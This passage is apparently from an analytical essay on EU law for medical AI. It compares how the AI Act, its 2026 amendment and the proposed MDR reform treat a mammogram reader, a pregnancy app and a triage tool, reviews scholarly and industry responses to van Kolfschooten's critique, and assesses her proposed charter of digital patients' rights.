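The table is based on three assumptions: the mammogram reader is in class IIa or higher, the pregnancy app has no medical purpose, and a hospital uses the triage tool in its emergency department.

| Tool | 2021 proposal | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mammogram reader | High-risk as a medical device; no rights for patients | High-risk from August 2027; patients can complain, but have no right under the Act to be told or to get an explanation | High-risk rules from 2 August 2028; the Commission may limit duties that overlap with the MDR |
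| Pregnancy app | Not high-risk; must disclose a chatbot | Not high-risk; must disclose a chatbot; users can complain about infringements | No change in classification; weaker AI literacy duty |
| Emergency triage tool | High-risk only if it was a medical device that needed outside assessment | High-risk from August 2026; patients must be told and can ask for an explanation; public hospitals must assess the impact on fundamental rights | High-risk rules from 2 December 2027; simpler paperwork for the impact assessment |

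The rules for the triage tool have changed most since 2021, and those for the pregnancy app least. If the triage tool is also a medical device, it falls under both sets of rules. The amendment requires the provider to follow the MDR's conformity assessment, but has no express rule on which of the two starting dates applies.

### The proposal to move medical devices out of the main rules

The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to products under Section A of Annex I, which lists the MDR. Almost none of the Act applies to high-risk products under Section B, such as aircraft. The EU is supposed to build similar requirements into the laws for each of those sectors.

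During the negotiations on the 2026 amendment, compromise texts in two European Parliament committees would have moved medical devices to Section B. The final amendment moved only machinery. But as Trevino (2026) notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the Commission had already proposed the same move for devices on 16 December 2025, in a separate reform of the MDR, COM(2025) 1023.

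The mammogram reader would keep its high-risk label, but under Article 2(2) only the classification rule, a provision on real-world testing and the Act's final articles would apply to it. The requirements on training data and human oversight would no longer apply directly, and neither would hospitals' duties, the AI literacy duty or the right to complain. Oddly, if the text is read literally, the literacy duty and the right to complain would still apply to a class I app but not to a class III device.

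Van Kolfschooten, Barry Solaiman and Daria Onitiu criticised the committee texts in Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026). They argued that if the safeguards were copied into device law, they would depend on future acts with no guaranteed timing or scope. They also stressed that the MDR focuses on manufacturers and places no comparable duties on hospitals. In a joint letter of 15 July, the Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME, 2026) gave a similar list of lost safeguards, including protection against automation bias.

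The 2026 amendment obliges the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. A similar deadline for medical devices would answer much of the objection about timing. But the requirements to be copied for machinery concern the product and its manufacturer, and don't include the duties of deployers in Article 26. If the device rules followed the same model, hospitals would still not have those duties.

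Patients would lose more from the weaker duties on companies and hospitals than from the loss of individual rights, because the Act gives patients treated with ordinary AI devices little beyond the right to complain. Trevino adds that the reform relaxes the classification rules for certain devices. If it moved some AI software from class IIa to class I, that software would lose its high-risk status under Article 6(1) even if devices stayed in Section A.

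Parliament's public health committee has approved its version of the reform. The committee largely kept the Commission's proposal but made some changes, according to *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026. The reform can become law only if the Council, which represents the member states, agrees to the same text. The Council appears not to have published a position by early December.

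## How scholars, campaigners and industry have used or disputed the argument

### Who cites the article

Among other scholars, Ebers (2024) makes the clearest use of the 2022 article, citing it three times in a paper about care robots, *AI Robotics in Healthcare Between the EU Medical Device Regulation*. Ebers, who teaches IT law at the University of Tartu, asks whether the MDR and the AI Act protect the health and safety of people treated or looked after by robots and chatbots, such as a virtual psychotherapist or a robot that monitors an older person. The paper concludes that neither law protects them adequately.

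Ebers first cites the article in a passage on the lack of standards for contact between devices and patients. Ebers argues that the division between EU product law and national rules for professionals fails when a machine deals with the patient directly, because rules for professionals can't guarantee the quality of the machine's program. The second citation, to page 106, probably supports the complaint that the Act "focuses on companies rather than humans". The third, to page 108, is in the discussion of health products that fall outside the high-risk category.

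Van Kolfschooten criticised the draft AI Act, and Ebers applies the same criticism to the adopted Act and to care robots. Ebers also wants basic rules and an external audit for every AI application in healthcare. Some of Ebers's criticism is too sweeping. Ebers writes that the Act creates no duties towards the people affected, but deployers who use an Annex III system to help make decisions about people must tell them so. Ebers also overlooks emergency triage, which the Act classes as high-risk even when the software isn't a medical device.

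Ebers adds that manufacturers of wellness apps may not be entirely free to avoid the MDR by labelling a product as non-medical, which makes the gap look less certain. In the "Active Two" case, Germany's Federal Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer's limits on a product's purpose must be comprehensible and not arbitrary. If they are arbitrary, the product is classified by its objective purpose. The CJEU has so far stressed the manufacturer's stated purpose, but it hasn't yet had to rule on a likely case of evasion.

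Van Kolfschooten also cites the article in her own paper proposing a charter of digital patients' rights. She uses it to support her argument about market entry and the claim that the AI Act deals with products rather than the rights of individuals. These citations are a good guide to what she thinks the article established, but they aren't independent support.

Several researchers outside law cite her later work instead. *Mapping the regulatory landscape for artificial intelligence in health* cites her 2023 article on the Council of Europe's AI convention. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025), a technical paper on explainable AI, discusses her 2024 article with van Oirschot as guidance for putting the Act into practice. In *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, Semedo, Valpaços and colleagues (2026) reviewed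 70 studies, including the 2024 article and her 2023 paper on age bias. They didn't include the 2022 article, but the review covered only studies of AI medical devices with an available full text, so the omission isn't a judgement on the article's quality.

### Scholars with similar conclusions

In *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union*, Barry Solaiman and Abeer Malik reach much the same view of the AI Act as van Kolfschooten, but they start from the balance of power between doctor and patient and fear that both will lose power to companies. Under the Act, the provider decides which of a system's remaining risks are acceptable and has no duty to consult patients. The hospital must then watch for risks it had no part in accepting. This adds a problem that van Kolfschooten largely leaves out, as she usually presents the doctor as the stronger party.

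Solaiman and Malik quote an earlier writer's argument that AI rules centred on companies are especially harmful in medicine because patients are so dependent. Van Kolfschooten makes the same point, but Solaiman and Malik don't name the writer in their text, so it is safer to treat theirs as parallel work than as a citation of her article.

They also examine two liability proposals from 2022. The Commission withdrew one, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025. The other, a revised Product Liability Directive, became law in 2024 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A patient injured because a heart monitor failed to raise an alarm should therefore find it easier to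 claim compensation. The directive does little for an uninjured patient who never learned that AI was involved.

Solaiman's later paper, *From Bench to Bedside*, takes much of its criticism of EU law from Ebers and doesn't name van Kolfschooten in the text. It is also parallel work, though it may have picked up some of her criticism through Ebers. Solaiman wants regulators to cover health AI from research through market approval to use in hospitals. He suggests adding an "AI Bill of Rights" to existing patient charters, with rights to an explanation, to simple redress and to opt out of AI where appropriate human alternatives exist. Dubai already has a binding policy that requires health AI to include a way to challenge significant decisions.

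Capella, in *How does Generative AI Affect Patients' Rights?*, examines privacy, autonomy and justice, but for generative AI in clinical practice.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the field is small and the scholars are mostly reading the same provisions. Solaiman and van Kolfschooten have also since campaigned together against moving medical devices out of the Act's main rules. Anyone can check that the Act gives individuals few rights. Showing that patients are worse off as a result is much harder, and neither Ebers nor Solaiman and Malik test this with hospital data.

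### The Health Action International campaign

The campaigning and the scholarship on health in the AI Act came partly from the same people. Health Action International published a guide to the draft Act for the health sector in February 2022, the same month that van Kolfschooten's article appeared. Janneke van Oirschot, one of the guide's two authors, later wrote about the adopted Act with van Kolfschooten. The University of Amsterdam's record of *EU Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* lists a related piece from van Kolfschooten's work with Health Action International, *Health protection is non-negotiable in the AI Act negotiations*.

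Legislators later met some of van Kolfschooten's requests, but that doesn't show that she or Health Action International caused the changes. Many civil society groups wanted rights for people affected by AI, and the rights legislators added apply across sectors. The right to an explanation also doesn't cover most AI medical devices, so health campaigners seem unlikely to have been behind it.

### The industry's objection to two sets of rules

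Medical technology companies object that the AI Act adds a second set of rules to products that the MDR already regulates. Semedo and colleagues cite two industry associations, MedTech Europe and COCIR, for the concern that overlapping requirements delay safe and effective products. They also cite Health Action International, so the concern isn't confined to industry.

According to Ebers, the AI Act and the MDR define terms such as "putting into service" differently. A device can be "high-risk" under the AI Act and medium-risk under the MDR. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, while the AI Act refers to an "appropriate balance" in the measures they take. A manufacturer that has to document one product under both laws can't always tell which law prevails.

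In the review by Semedo and colleagues, 62 of the 70 studies reported problems with the regulatory framework, more than for any other subject. Harmonised standards for AI medical devices didn't exist, and some companies were using American guidance to navigate European procedures. The count shows that researchers often mention regulatory problems, but it doesn't measure how long the AI Act delays a product. MedTech Europe, a trade association, estimates that AI could save about 400,000 lives and €200 billion a year in Europe, but the estimate doesn't cover the cost of regulation.

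The main reply is that the two laws do different jobs. Van Kolfschooten wrote in 2023 that the Act could be said to add a "fundamental rights" layer to device law. Official guidance partly supports this. As Solaiman reports in *From Bench to Bedside*, the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and AI Board said jointly that the device rules "do not explicitly address risks specific to AI systems", which is a good answer to the claim that the MDR is already sufficient.

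The argument doesn't address the complaint about paperwork. But the AI Act already lets manufacturers combine their technical documents, and the body that assesses a device under the MDR checks the AI requirements in the same procedure. The 2026 amendment also allows the Commission to limit duplicate duties. The remaining objection is mostly about legal uncertainty. Ebers would accept a rule that gave priority either to the MDR where the laws overlap or to the AI Act where it is more specific, as long as manufacturers knew which rule applied.

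#### Would a separate law for medical AI be better?

The two sides are closer on whether medicine needs its own AI rules than their campaigns suggest. Ebers proposes examining whether such rules should replace the general ones, because they could take better account of therapy and care. In slides from June 2024, van Kolfschooten listed an "EU Medical AI Act" and changes to the MDR on data quality, transparency and oversight as separate options. Yet in 2026 she opposed moving medical devices out of the AI Act's main rules.

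These positions are consistent, because she wants medical rules that add protection, whereas moving devices out of the AI Act could leave hospitals without their duties under it. But people who want that move can still use her argument that a law for all sectors neglects healthcare. The argument supports her own conclusion only when combined with her other claim, that patients need rights and that hospitals as well as manufacturers should have duties.

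### The objection that the Act regulates too much

A broader objection is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Ebers, although critical of the gaps in protection, makes one of the better arguments for this objection. The Act concentrates on risks and contains little about benefits, while the MDR lets a manufacturer justify a risk by showing that the benefits outweigh it. This matters for opaque models because some are more accurate than interpretable ones. If a strict transparency rule kept a more accurate cancer test off the market, some patients would be worse protected.

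Products that keep learning raise a similar problem under the MDR. The bodies that assess devices don't certify software that continues to learn in use, so the manufacturer has to freeze it and needs a new assessment if later learning significantly changes its safety or performance. Ebers thinks this is appropriate given the risk of death or disability, but favours regular audits of such systems and discusses a proposal to approve a list of changes in advance. Solaiman describes similar plans in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. He also notes that Europe already has too few assessment bodies, so additional checks could lengthen the wait.

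None of this refutes van Kolfschooten's argument, because the EU can regulate a mammogram reader too heavily and still regulate a pregnancy app too lightly. Most authors in the review by Semedo and colleagues consider AI medical devices heavily regulated, but some still see gaps, such as AI companies' access to clinical information. The objection also mainly concerns manufacturers' duties. A duty to tell a patient that AI read her scan would fall on the hospital and wouldn't require another product assessment.

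Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues (2026) note in *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* that some ethicists think clinicians may have to tell patients when they use AI, while others fear that compulsory disclosure could do more harm. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues suggest that when nobody can explain an AI tool's output, doctors should at least be able to justify relying on it, with evidence that it helps and attention to what the patient values. They acknowledge that a patient who wants to contest a decision or find out what went wrong may still need an explanation.

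### A charter of digital patients' rights

Van Kolfschooten's most detailed remedy is the charter she published in the journal *Digital Society* in April 2025. It would combine the fourteen core rights she had found in all member states with five new ones, which she took from existing proposals in other fields.

| Proposed right | What it would give patients | Some sources she builds on |
|---|---|---|
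| Not to be subject to automated medical decision-making | In some circumstances, the right to refuse care based on AI and get a less automated alternative | European Convention, Art. 8; GDPR, Art. 22; the SCHUFA judgment |
| Meaningful human contact | Personal contact in care, for example where a home uses care robots | EU Charter, Art. 1; European Convention, Art. 8 |
| Mental privacy | Control over brain data | EU Charter, Arts. 7 and 8; proposals for "neurorights" |
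| Digital health literacy | The knowledge and skills to understand and use digital health tools | Oviedo Convention, Art. 5; the UN covenant on social rights, Art. 12 |
| Access to new healthcare technologies | A share in technologies that are generally available, but no claim to a particular tool | The same UN covenant, Art. 15 |

The first right would make the most difference to patients. It would cover AI that only assists a doctor, where it is very uncertain how Article 22 of the GDPR applies. It could also be expensive, since hospitals would have to keep staff who can do the work without AI, and those staff may get out of practice. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues cite a study in which endoscopists who had regularly used AI found fewer adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, when they worked without it. If that effect is common, patients who refuse AI may get worse care than they would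 have had before the hospital adopted it. Solaiman's version, which lets patients opt out only where an appropriate human alternative exists, is weaker but easier to deliver.

The case for a separate right to mental privacy is less convincing. Van Kolfschooten writes that brain information as such doesn't currently count as personal data in law. But the GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, and a brain recording in a patient's file is health data. A new right might still help protect people from attempts to infer or alter their thoughts.

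She also believes the five rights could win consensus in the EU. She chose them based on legal and ethical literature and 1984 criteria for new human rights, and offers no survey of patients. Nord-Bronzyk and colleagues think there is still too little evidence of what patients with different conditions and backgrounds want from AI in their care. Some may care more about a shorter wait or a lower error rate than about human contact at every stage.

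#### The legal route

Van Kolfschooten wants an EU regulation in the long term. She rejects an amendment to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights because every member state would have to agree, and a directive because states could implement it differently. For now, given the political climate, she proposes a Council recommendation. It wouldn't be binding, but governments could use it to guide policy and courts to interpret existing rights. She concedes that the European Parliament would have no proper part in adopting it.

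The recommendation largely avoids the objection that the EU has little power over healthcare, because it would not harmonise national laws. The objection would apply to a regulation, and Ebers doubts whether European harmonisation in this area is possible. Van Kolfschooten answers that the EU lets AI products onto the market and should therefore protect patients from the risks. That is a good reason for the EU to act, but it doesn't give the EU the legal power to do so. She would still have to fit each right under one of the treaty articles she names. Protection of medical data fits easily under Article 16, but a right to human contact in a care home is much harder to place.

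Van Kolfschooten's proposed charter is also weak in scope, because it would apply only to EU institutions and to member states when they implement EU law. She argues that patients' rights must also apply against private actors, such as technology companies and private healthcare providers. A patient in a private clinic would usually need another law to rely on the charter against the clinic or a software company.

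#### Impact assessments by hospitals

In the 2024 slides, Van Kolfschooten listed a more modest idea as a question for discussion, "human rights impact assessments" by hospitals, alongside quality labels and minimum accuracy percentages. Hospitals could start these assessments without waiting for the EU, and could include ordinary AI medical devices, which the AI Act's duty to assess the impact on fundamental rights does not cover.

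Its value would depend on what hospitals had to find out and whether they could act on it. A tool could meet a minimum accuracy percentage, for example, and still have a high error rate in a small group of patients. A hospital considering software that reads mammograms could instead ask for results by age, ethnicity and breast density, and refuse to buy it if the manufacturer had none. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a small clinic with one supplier might have to take what it was offered.
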